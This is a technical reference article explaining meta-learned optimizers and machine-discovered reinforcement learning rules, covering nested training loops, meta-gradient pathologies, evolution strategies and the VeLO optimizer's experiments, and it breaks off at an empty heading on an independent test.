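# Meta-learned optimizers and machine-discovered reinforcement learning rules

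## Learning rules, two nested loops and the comparison with evolution

Meta-learned optimizers and machine-discovered reinforcement learning rules are procedures, found by automated search, for training neural networks. A network's learning rule, or update rule, is the procedure that turns data or reward into changes in the network. People have written nearly all such rules by hand, but an outer process can instead train many networks with a candidate rule, measure how well they turn out, adjust the rule and repeat. The idea is much older than its results. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take in their own weights and predict updates to them, with an evolutionary algorithm as the search method. Biological evolution is a natural comparison because it also produced learners, but how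 far the comparison holds depends on the details of both processes.

### Weights, losses, gradients and optimizers

A neural network is a large arithmetic expression that computes an output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights. Most weights are the strengths of connections between simple units called neurons. A fully connected network of $N$ neurons has $N^2$ connection strengths and $N$ thresholds (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning*), so a network of a thousand neurons has about a million weights.

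Training needs a measure of how badly the network is doing. The loss is that measure: a single number, lower when the network's outputs come closer to the right answers. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

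Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $f$ for the loss, $\nabla f(\theta_t)$ for the gradient, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. For a network with one weight and the loss $(\theta - 3)^2$, the gradient at $\theta = 5$ is 4, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the weight moves to 4.6 and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. Real training repeats this step many times and usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy.

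The optimizer is the part of a learning rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In plain gradient descent it just multiplies by $-\alpha$. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced and which *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most commonly used optimizers, does more. For each weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, $\hat m_t$, and a running average of recent squared gradients, $\hat v_t$ (the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero). The step is then

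$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. What Adam adds, in words, is a memory and a separate step size for every weight. If the gradient for some weight has kept pointing the same way, the fraction is close to 1 in size and the weight moves by about $\alpha$. If the gradient keeps flipping sign, the first average cancels out and the weight barely moves. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand changes almost nothing, because the factor appears above and below the line. Kingma and Ba recommend $\alpha = 0.001$, decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, as settings that worked on the problems they tested.

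So Adam contains a good deal of human judgement: which averages to keep, how to combine them, how fast to forget. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, handed those choices to a second, much smaller neural network:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

The function $g$ is a learned optimizer, and $\phi$ denotes its adjustable numbers, called meta-parameters. The update no longer has a minus sign or a learning rate because meta-training must find both the direction and the length of each step. The small network also carries a state from one step to the next, so it can use past gradients much as Adam does through its averages. VeLO, a learned optimizer that Google researchers released in 2022, follows the same general plan with far more compute.

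### Learning from reward

Everything so far assumed that someone can supply right answers. In reinforcement learning nobody does. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, along with a new state. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

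$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The agent therefore has a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner.

The simplest way to improve a policy is to let the agent act for a whole episode, add up the rewards, and shift the weights so that the actions it took become more probable in proportion to the return. This is a policy gradient method. It works but learns slowly, because the return after any one action also depends on luck and on all the later actions, so a good move in a badly played game looks like a bad one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the standard remedy of training a second predictor, the critic, alongside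 the policy. The critic estimates the value function, which is the expected return from a given state under the current policy. The learning rule can then credit an action with the difference between what followed it and the critic's estimate, which is far less noisy than the raw return.

The critic has to learn too, and here the rule uses a trick. Today's return equals today's reward plus the discounted return from tomorrow, so a consistent value function $V$ should satisfy

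$$V(s_t) \approx r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

on average. The right-hand side serves as the target, the output towards which the learning rule pushes the prediction on the left. Since the target itself contains a prediction, practitioners call this bootstrapping. It saves waiting until the end of an episode to learn anything.

A reinforcement learning rule has two parts, which *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) calls "what to predict" and "how to learn from it". For hand-written rules, people settled the first part long ago by choosing to predict the expected return. A search for a complete rule must also choose what to predict, which is difficult because a prediction earns no reward by itself. It affects the policy only over many updates, through the way the rule uses it, so the search must find a meaningful prediction and a use for it more or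 less together. In Oh and colleagues' set-up, the agent outputs a policy and a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and the rule supplies targets for both. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes those numbers as a generalization of the value function, with properties that come from meta-learning. Rules that an automated search finds in this way are called discovered RL rules. The most prominent is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025.

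### The inner loop and the outer loop

The inner loop is the training of one network under a fixed or slowly changing learning rule. One complete inner loop, from a fresh network to the end of its training, is a lifetime. The outer loop, or meta-training, changes the rule according to how well inner loops turn out. One round goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a task, such as a dataset or a game, and create a fresh network for it.
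2. Train the network with the current rule.
3. Measure how well the trained network does.
4. Repeat for other tasks, then adjust the meta-parameters so that the measured results improve.

In practice the outer loop often makes its adjustments partway through a lifetime, without waiting for the end. Hospedales and colleagues write the whole arrangement as one optimization inside another. With $\phi$ for the meta-parameters and $i$ for the tasks, a simplified version is:

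$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{\text{outer}}_i\big(\theta_i^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}^{\text{inner}}_i(\theta, \phi)$$

On the right, each network finds good weights for its own task, given the rule. On the left, the outer loop searches for the rule whose networks end up best. The inner loop depends on $\phi$ but cannot change it. The two loops can use different losses. The inner loop usually works on training examples, while the outer loop scores the result on examples not used in training. The outer score can also reward fast learning or robustness to noisy data.

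Several kinds of outer loop exist. One uses the meta-gradient, the derivative of a learner's later performance with respect to the meta-parameters, which is computed by working backwards through the learner's updates. This takes a lot of memory, so researchers usually judge the rule over a limited number of inner-loop steps, called an unroll. Andrychowicz and colleagues, for instance, trained small networks for 100 steps and used unrolls of 20. Evolution strategies avoid the backward pass by perturbing the meta-parameters at random, running the inner loops, and moving towards the perturbations that scored better. Program search looks for a rule written as readable code or formulas instead of a small neural network. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) insist on separating the learned algorithm from the process that learns it.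 This advice is sound because quite different searches can produce the same form of rule.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that human effort shifts from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and choosing which parts of the algorithm the search may alter. A rule can also fit its training tasks too closely, just as a network can with its training examples. Transfer refers to how well a finished rule works on tasks, network sizes or training lengths that were absent from meta-training.

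"Learning to learn" covers more than learned rules. Training can produce weights for one task, starting weights for later learning, or the rule that changes the weights, and these are easy to confuse. The best-known method for finding starting weights is MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning). Its reinforcement learning version takes one policy gradient step on a new task, measures how well the resulting policy performs, and adjusts the starting weights to improve that performance. Only the starting weights are learned, and the step itself remains ordinary policy gradient. Conventional pretraining also produces starting weights, but as Hospedales and colleagues note, it has no outer objective that scores them by how well later learning goes.

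Starting weights and a learning rule differ in size and in which networks they can be used with. A set of starting weights has one entry for each weight in the network, possibly hundreds of millions, and fits only one network design. Andrychowicz and colleagues' optimizer has two layers of 20 units and processes every weight separately with the same meta-parameters, so it can be applied to other networks, though it may not work well on them. Oh and colleagues designed their reinforcement learning rule in a similar way. It receives inputs such as the reward and the probability of the chosen action, but never the observation itself, so the same rule can train an agent in a grid of squares or in a video game.

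Some networks adapt to new tasks through their activations, the temporary values that flow through a network while it runs, instead of through a learned rule for updating their weights. RL², the standard example in Beck and colleagues' survey, uses a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each moment to the next. The network receives the latest observation together with its previous action and reward, and the outer loop trains its weights across many tasks. The weights can then stay frozen, and the network still improves with experience on a new task because its internal state accumulates information about what has led to reward. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this inner learning can have very different properties from the algorithm that trained the weights. A network that keeps improving with its weights fixed is learning through its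 activations, since a learned optimizer has no effect unless it can change the weights.

The distinction is less sharp than the test suggests, since one can always call the recurrent network's weights the "rule" and its internal state the thing the rule changes, as Beck and colleagues do in their notation. The practical differences are still large. Learning in activations is quick and needs little data, but RL² starts with a new internal state on every new task. Hospedales and colleagues also report that networks of this kind have difficulty absorbing a large training set and usually perform less well on unfamiliar tasks. The rules in the following sections change weights.

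### Evolution as an outer loop

Zador describes two nested optimization processes in animals, an outer loop of evolution that acts across generations and an inner loop of learning that acts within one individual's life. Evolution shapes the brain only through the genome, which encodes rules for wiring neurons together. In this picture, genes specify the machinery for learning, and experience supplies what is learned. For example, a young rat forms a map of space in its hippocampus the first time it explores an open area outside the nest, so the capacity for mapping is innate, while the content of the map comes from the places the rat visits. The picture is a simplification, because animals are also born with specific abilities. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) begins with spiders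 that can build a web soon after birth.

"Like evolution" can mean many things, so the comparison here uses five specific features, listed below. The list is this reference's own. An automated process could have some of these features without the others.

1. The outer process stores the machinery and not what was learned with it. A squirrel that remembers where it buried its nuts passes on genes for building a brain that remembers, and the locations die with the squirrel.
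2. Each lifetime starts afresh. A newborn grows a new brain from its genome and does not take over a parent's brain halfway through training. An outer process could have the first feature and lack this one, if it stored only improvements to the machinery while the same learner carried on from round to round.
3. Far more learning happens inside lifetimes than in the outer process. A generation alters the genome slightly, while a single animal goes on adjusting its connections throughout its life. This feature is the hardest to measure, because counting updates, examples or bits of stored information may give different answers.
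4. The outer process is scored on something the learner does not itself pursue. Zador treats evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm in which the reward is the number of progeny. An animal looks for food, warmth, safety and mates, and keeps no tally of descendants to steer by.
5. The outer process varies blindly and selects, without foresight. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection keeps the ones whose carriers reproduced. A process with foresight would work out, before it made a change, which direction was likely to raise the score.

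## Theory: how an outer loop improves a learning rule and where its signal fails

To improve a learning rule, an outer loop has to determine which changes would make it better. If the rule is differentiable, the meta-gradient can be used for this, but it is often unreliable. Over a short stretch of training it can point the wrong way, and over a long stretch it can become too large or noisy to be useful. A network with one or two weights is enough to show most of these problems.

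### The nested objective and its derivative

Let $\tau$ be a task from some distribution of tasks $\mathcal{D}$, with loss $f_\tau$. A fresh network with weights $\theta_0$ goes through $T$ steps of a rule $U$ whose meta-parameters are $\phi$. The nested objective is then to minimise the expected later loss:

$$\min_\phi M(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f_\tau(\theta_T)\big], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, \phi)$$

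The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks, random starting weights and random batches of data. Many outer loops sum the losses at all $T$ steps instead of using only the last one, as Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) do in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. Ideally $T$ would cover a whole lifetime, but in practice it is usually the length of a shorter unroll, and the choice of $T$ matters a great deal.

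The meta-parameters enter at every step, and a change at an early step also moves the starting point of every later step. The chain rule keeps track of both effects:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\phi} = A_t \frac{d\theta_t}{d\phi} + B_t, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta_t}, \quad B_t = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \phi}$$

$B_t$ is the direct effect of the meta-parameters on step $t$. $A_t$, called the Jacobian, describes how a small shift in the weights before the step becomes a shift after it. Applying the equation $T$ times gives the meta-gradient for one task:

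$$\frac{dM}{d\phi} = \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(A_{T-1} A_{T-2} \cdots A_{t+1}\big)\, B_t$$

Take the loss $f(\theta) = \frac{h}{2}\theta^2$, where the curvature $h$ sets how steeply the sides rise. Start at $\theta_0 = 1$ and use plain gradient descent with step size $a$, which is the only meta-parameter. Every step multiplies the weight by $1 - ah$, so the loss after $T$ steps is

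$$\frac{h}{2}(1-ah)^{2T}, \qquad \text{with meta-gradient} \qquad -h^2\,T\,(1-ah)^{2T-1}$$

With $h = 1$, $a = 0.1$ and $T = 5$, the loss is 0.174 and the meta-gradient is about $-1.94$. The sum gives the same meta-gradient. The direct effect of the first step is $-1$, which four later factors of 0.9 shrink to $-0.656$. The direct effect of the second step is $-0.9$, which three factors shrink to the same value. All five contributions are equal and add up to $-3.28$, and multiplying by the final gradient of 0.590 gives $-1.94$. The minus sign means that a larger step size would have lowered the loss. Raising $a$ to 0.11 reduces it to 0.156.

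*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) derives the same expression for a step size on any smooth loss, with $I - aH$ in place of $1 - ah$. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, which extends curvature to many weights.

### What the calculation costs

A program can compute the sum from either end. Forward mode updates $d\theta_t/d\phi$ as the network trains and stores no history, but its computation grows with the number of meta-parameters, so it suits a rule with one or two. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, starts from the final gradient and multiplies backwards, giving the derivatives for all meta-parameters in a single sweep. The sweep uses the intermediate values of every step in reverse order, so the computer must store them.

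Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) describe the memory requirements in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. Without any memory-saving technique, memory grows as $T$ times the combined size of the activations, the weights and the optimizer's state. Checkpointing stores only the weights and the optimizer state at each step and uses extra computation to recompute the activations when the backward sweep reaches that step. Memory then holds the activations, usually the largest item, for one step at a time instead of all $T$. According to Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, spacing the checkpoints further apart can make memory for $N$ steps grow with $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$, so 10,000 steps need room for roughly 100.

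Mixed-mode differentiation saves memory inside each inner-loop step. Each step computes a gradient with a backward pass, and standard software backpropagates through that pass and stores its intermediate values. The outer sweep uses only the product of the Hessian and a vector from that pass. The Hessian is symmetric, so the vector can multiply it from either side with the same result. Multiplying from the right gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector, and forward mode can compute this without storing the inner backward pass. The sweep across steps still runs backwards.

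Kemaev and colleagues tested this on language models of 57 to 306 million weights. Working memory fell by about 75% in four fifths of the configurations, and the median time saving was 12%. The memory figure excludes the stored weights and optimizer states, which still grow with $T$, and the unrolls in these tests had only 2, 4 or 8 steps. For DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues computed their meta-gradients using both mixed-mode differentiation and recursive checkpointing. Reducing memory use makes longer unrolls possible but does not improve the quality of the signal they produce.

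### Exploding meta-gradients

With $a = 2.1$ in the example, each training step multiplies the weight by $-1.1$, so the weight jumps over the minimum and lands further away on the other side. After 100 steps, the loss is about 95 million and the meta-gradient is about 17 billion. The meta-gradient has the correct sign, since a smaller step size would reduce the loss, but an outer loop that changed $a$ in proportion to it would move $a$ far past any useful value.

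The growth comes from the product of Jacobians. If the typical $A_t$ stretches some direction by a factor above 1, the product grows exponentially with the length of the unroll. If every factor is below 1, the product shrinks exponentially, and early steps contribute almost nothing to the signal.

The loss in this example also explodes, which makes the problem easy to notice. It can be harder to notice in real inner loops, where the loss can look ordinary while the meta-gradient is enormous. This happens because the training is chaotic, so tiny changes in the rule lead to very different trained networks. Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, holding all randomness fixed. The runs started out together but ended with drastically different weights. A plot of such a system's final loss against a meta-parameter is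 a jagged line with near-vertical drops. The derivative at any point on that line is correct, but it gives the slope over a stretch too short for the outer loop to use.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* treats this as a general problem. Metz and colleagues differentiated through three systems: a learned optimizer training a small digit-recognition network, a simulated walking robot, and a simulation of disks packed into a box. In each system, the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, at least for some settings. For the robot, gradients exploded when the starting policy's Jacobians had many eigenvalues (stretching factors) larger than 1 in size, but not when the policy was scaled down so that the eigenvalues were near 1. Training with gradients through 400 steps of the robot's motion produced no useful policy, even with an extensive search over settings and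 a cap on gradient size. The learned-optimizer result should be read with more care, because they chose the most unstable of ten candidates and report that many random directions were flat and well behaved. The paper therefore shows how gradients can explode, but not how often this will happen in an outer loop.

A milder form of the problem occurs even when training is stable. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies inner loops that converge steadily while the error in their derivatives first rises and later falls. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) had already bounded this error for quadratic losses. The one-weight example shows the same behavior when $a = 0.1$. The weight gets closer to 0 at every step. Its limit does not depend on $a$, so its derivative with respect to $a$ should also go to 0, but the derivative grows in size from 1 after one step to 3.87 after nine or ten before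 shrinking.

### Short-horizon bias

Truncated backpropagation splits a lifetime into windows and drops every product of Jacobians that crosses from one window into the next. This keeps the meta-gradient small and memory use low, but it also changes which rule appears best.

To see how, give the example a second weight. One direction has curvature 1, the other has curvature 0.1, and both weights start at 1, so the loss begins at 0.55. The best single step size for the loss after one step is about 1.01, while for the loss after 50 steps it is about 1.78:

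| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.040 | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1.78 | 0.341 | $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ |

A step size of 1.01 removes almost all the error in the steep direction in one step, but reduces the error in the shallow direction by only 10% per step. With a step size of 1.78, the weight overshoots in the steep direction and its error there shrinks by about 22% per step, while the error in the shallow direction shrinks by 18% per step. The larger step size gives a lower loss from the tenth step on, and by step 50 its loss is about 7,500 times lower, but an outer loop with a one-step window would never find it.

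This example is simpler than what researchers usually call short-horizon bias, since it has no noise and only one fixed step size. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) let the outer loop choose a new step size and momentum (the share of the previous step carried into the next) at every step. On a noiseless quadratic loss, the best choice for the next step is then also the best in the long run. The bias appears when gradients are noisy and curvature is uneven, as they are in most neural network training.

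Their main test used noisy gradients and 1,000 directions of different curvature. A schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25. A well-chosen fixed setting reached 42.19, and a greedy schedule, which always chose the best setting for the next step, reached only 63.86. The greedy schedule cut the step size early because smaller steps damp the random jitter in the steep directions, which lowers the loss immediately. After that, the steps were too small to make much progress along the shallow directions.

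Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They fitted a decaying learning rate for a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. At step 20,000, the training loss under the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times the loss under the 20,000-step schedule. The gap in classification error was less drastic, but the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained. The outer loop had plenty of time to optimize, so a weak search does not explain the failure, and a better search would arrive at a poor schedule more reliably.

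Using many windows per lifetime does not by itself fix the bias from truncation. In a 2018 experiment, Metz and colleagues started Adam's learning rate close to its best value and ran the outer loop over 10,000 steps, split into windows of various lengths. With short windows, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and made the results worse. The truncated gradients, summed over a lifetime, were anti-correlated with the true gradient.

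So the outer loop's gradient is biased when unrolls are short and explodes when they are long. Every known remedy adds computation, noise or assumptions.

### Evolution strategies, with and without truncation

Evolution strategies do without the chain rule. With $N$ random perturbations $\epsilon_i$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, each tried in both directions, they estimate the slope as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i \big[ M(\phi + \epsilon_i) - M(\phi - \epsilon_i) \big]$$

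In the one-weight example, step sizes of 0.11 and 0.09 give losses of 0.156 and 0.195 after five steps. Dividing the difference in loss by 0.02 gives a slope of $-1.94$, which matches the meta-gradient to two decimals. This estimate needs two forward runs and no stored history.

The formula estimates the slope of a smoothed objective, which averages the original over meta-parameters near $\phi$. On a jagged objective, smoothing helps by removing the near-vertical drops. The estimate contains no Jacobians, so it does not explode as long as the losses stay bounded. In 2018, Metz and colleagues compared the variance of backpropagated gradients with that of evolution strategies while meta-training an optimizer. The variance of the backpropagated gradient was about five orders of magnitude lower at the start but about twenty orders of magnitude higher later, while that of evolution strategies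 stayed the same. They therefore combined the two estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance.

Each perturbation needs its own training runs, which takes a lot of computation, and an estimate from scores alone becomes less efficient roughly in proportion to the number of meta-parameters. This is tolerable for a learned optimizer with a thousand meta-parameters but infeasible for one with a billion. Full unrolls also allow only one update of the rule per lifetime, and shortening them reintroduces the short-horizon bias.

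Persistent evolution strategies were designed for this last problem, by Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*. The method works like this:

1. Start several copies of the inner loop, each with its own network.
2. For each window of a few steps, draw a new perturbation of the meta-parameters for each copy and train that copy with it.
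3. Multiply the loss in the window by the sum of all perturbations the copy has had so far, and not only by the latest one.
4. Average over the copies, update the rule, and let every copy continue from where it stopped.

The running sum removes the bias by crediting every perturbation that affected the loss. The loss in the tenth window, for example, depends on all ten perturbations so far, but ordinary truncated evolution strategies credit only the tenth. When Vicol and colleagues meta-trained a learned optimizer over lifetimes of 1,000 steps in windows of 4 steps, persistent evolution strategies reached lower losses than truncated ones and gave more consistent results across different starting points.

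Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the blurred objective. They prove the same for the true gradient only when the loss is quadratic. Once the outer loop updates the rule between windows, the saved networks also carry the effects of older versions of the rule. Small updates reduce this mismatch but don't remove it. Storing the copies also takes memory, and the estimate can get noisier as more perturbations are summed. In a small text-prediction experiment, cutting a fixed sequence into more windows first lowered the variance, then increased it linearly. Mixing in the backpropagated gradient of the latest window reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100 but again required a differentiable loss.

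The method is still in use. Huang and colleagues use it to estimate meta-gradients in windows of 50 steps. They restart some unrolls from saved networks to reach later parts of training.

### Bootstrapped targets

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) keep backpropagation in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* but change what the rule has to achieve within the window. The learner takes $K$ steps under the rule and reaches $\theta_K$. It then carries on for more steps under the same rule, with an ordinary gradient step at the end, and arrives at a point $\tilde\theta$. The outer loop treats $\tilde\theta$ as a fixed target and changes the meta-parameters so that the first $K$ steps end closer to it:

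$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta\, \nabla_\phi\, \mu\big(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K(\phi)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the outer loop's step size and $\mu$ is a measure of distance, for instance between the policies that the two sets of weights produce. As in bootstrapping a value function, a later point based on more information serves as the target for an earlier one. Only the first $K$ steps enter the backward sweep, so the extra steps require forward computation but not the memory or long Jacobian products needed to backpropagate through them.

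In the two-weight example with a one-step window, the ordinary meta-gradient is zero at a step size of 1.01, so the outer loop stops there. If the outer loop instead minimizes the squared distance between the weights and a target 50 steps further on, the step size rises, but only to about 1.09, still far from 1.78. One step cannot cover the distance that 50 steps cover, and getting as close as possible in one step is a different goal from doing best after 50. The result also depends on the target and the distance measure, both of which people have to choose.

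Flennerhag and colleagues prove that suitable targets improve performance, and that some improve it more than the standard meta-gradient does. Their proofs assume noiseless gradients and sufficiently small updates, and guarantee improvement only in the loss after those same $K$ steps. The benefit over a whole noisy lifetime therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### Transfer to other tasks

Even with a perfect gradient estimate and unlimited time, an outer loop would only find the best rule for the tasks in $\mathcal{D}$ and the training length $T$. Statistical theory can give some guarantees for new tasks drawn from the same distribution. A guarantee for tasks of a different kind requires an assumption about how they resemble the old ones, and the objective does not provide one.

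The failure can be abrupt. The step size of 1.78 is optimal for curvatures of 1 and 0.1 over 50 steps. On a new task with a curvature of 1.2, it multiplies the weight by $-1.14$ at every step, and after 50 steps the loss exceeds 200,000. The short-sighted step size of 1.01 converges on that task. Better optimization on the training tasks made this rule more fragile, because the best step size for long training lies close to the edge of instability. Learned rules with thousands of meta-parameters are harder to analyse than a single step size, so claims about their transfer rely on tests. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested their optimizers on networks far larger than those in meta-training and reported that the optimizers worked.

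### How much information the outer loop uses

The methods also differ in how much information they get from one lifetime. The run with $a = 0.1$ ended at a loss of 0.174, which alone does not show whether $a$ should go up or down. Selection by outcome therefore needs at least one more run with a different step size. The meta-gradient gives the direction from the single run because it uses the weight at each of the five steps and the effect of each change on the final result.

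Backpropagation provides more information than a score does, and the difference grows with the number of meta-parameters. For a rule with a thousand meta-parameters, one lifetime yields a thousand derivatives by backpropagation but only one score. Evolution strategies estimate a slope by combining many scores, and natural selection also acts only on outcomes. The extra derivatives help only while the product of Jacobians does not explode. In the long unrolls that Metz and colleagues measured in 2018, scores were a far better guide than derivatives.

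## Experiments with learned optimizers: VeLO, its independent test and its cheaper successors

Researchers tried to learn simple update rules for very small networks in the early 1990s, and Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea for modern networks in 2016. In 2017, Olga Wichrowska and colleagues split the optimizer into levels and trained it on many synthetic tasks. Luke Metz and colleagues moved to more realistic tasks in 2020. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) scaled this work up, using about a hundred times as much computation. Its outer loop estimated the gradient using only scores from complete training runs. This avoids exploding meta-gradients and the bias of short windows, but it requires more computation than the other options.

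### How VeLO computes an update

VeLO (versatile learned optimizer) has two levels, mainly for reasons of cost. A network has far more weights than layers, so anything that runs once per weight has to be tiny, while something that runs once per layer can be fairly large. The upper level is a recurrent network with 512 units, which runs once for each block of weights, such as the connection matrix of one layer. The lower level is a network with two hidden layers of four units each, which runs once for every single weight. One step goes like this:

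1. The optimizer updates its running averages. For every weight it keeps averages of the gradient over three time spans and an average of the squared gradient, much as Adam does. It also keeps averages of the loss.
2. For each block, the recurrent network receives summary statistics of these averages, the share of the planned training already done, and signals that show whether the loss has been falling, flat or rising. A pooling step passes some information between blocks.
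3. The recurrent network outputs a step-size number $c_{\text{lr}}$ and a list of mixing coefficients. The coefficients blend a stored bank of tiny networks into one tiny network for that block.
4. The tiny network receives the features of each weight in the block and outputs a direction $d$ for it.

With $p$ for the weights in the block and $\lVert p \rVert_2$ for their overall length, Metz and colleagues write the change to a weight as

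$$\Delta p = 0.001 \cdot d \cdot \exp(0.001 \cdot c_{\text{lr}}) \cdot \lVert p \rVert_2$$

The tiny network also outputs a magnitude that affects the step, although the printed formula omits it. People chose the running averages and the scaling by $\lVert p \rVert_2$. Meta-training determined almost everything else, including the size of each step and how it changes during training. Step sizes differ by up to six orders of magnitude between blocks.

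VeLO takes about 46 times as long as plain gradient descent to update each weight. This matters less when computing the gradient takes up most of a training step, and Metz and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2% for a language model with 540 billion weights. In their experiments, the overhead ranged from very little to twice the time of the training itself, largely because many programs made every chip repeat the optimizer's work.

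### Tasks, outer loop and the 4,000 TPU-months

No ready-made collection of training tasks existed, so the team wrote a generator. It picks a type of network (image classifiers, language models, networks that compress images, or other learned optimizers), then draws the dataset, width, depth, activation function and batch size at random. It also alters some tasks, for instance by delaying the gradients by a few steps or lowering the numerical precision. A separate neural network predicts how long each task would take, and the generator rejects most of the slow ones. This kept the compute needed for meta-training manageable but made the tasks small, and few of the networks had as many as 25 million weights.

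The outer score was the training loss at the end of a lifetime, and the search used evolution strategies. Lifetimes lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps, and up to 200,000 in the last phase. Because losses on different tasks have different scales, the team rescaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging. Metz and colleagues concede that this leaves the outer loop without a well-defined overall objective, but the rescaling worked better than the alternatives they tried.

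In the first phase, each update of the meta-parameters used results from 131,072 tasks. Lifetimes drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale between 200 and 20,000 steps average about 4,300 steps, so each update took more than half a billion inner-loop steps.

The run took about four weeks on up to roughly 4,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for a total of about 4,000 TPU-months. During the run, the team changed the batch size and learning rate by hand, moved to larger tasks when the rule began to overfit the small ones, and went back to an earlier version after some test runs diverged. They also extended the lifetimes when long runs went badly. Metz and colleagues call the procedure ad hoc and hard to replicate. They had the resources for only one full run, so nobody knows how much a second would differ.

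### VeLO's own tests

The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each train on one chip in under an hour. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for each task, then measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, including over four times as many on about half of them and over 16 times as many on about 14%.

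These ratios measure training steps rather than time. The Adam baseline also appears to have used a constant learning rate. In practice, people lower the rate towards the end of training, which usually makes the loss drop quickly. VeLO has learned to make smaller updates at that stage, so part of the measured speed-up may come from this. A harder comparison used NAdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning-rate decay schedule and 1,000 combinations of settings for each task. A single run of VeLO still did better on more than 85% of the tasks. This is the best evidence for VeLO, though the tasks resemble those in meta-training.

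The team also tested VeLO on six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that runs machine learning benchmarks. On five, VeLO matched or beat the training loss of the best of 20 random settings of Adam with warm-up and decay. On the sixth, a graph network that predicts properties of molecules, it ranked near the middle of the Adam runs.

VeLO performed worse as the networks grew. On image networks with roughly 300 million and 650 million weights, it fell behind an Adam set-up that researchers had tuned by hand for over a year. On a 100-million-weight language model, many runs diverged until the team added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights but introduces a setting that someone has to choose. On a model with 8 billion weights, VeLO did worse per step than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, even with batches four times as large. Metz and colleagues put VeLO's limit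 at about 500 million weights and 200,000 steps.

VeLO's training tasks did not include reinforcement learning. When VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot with a standard policy gradient method, the robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam. With evolution strategies instead of policy gradients, the robot learned only to stand still.

### The independent test

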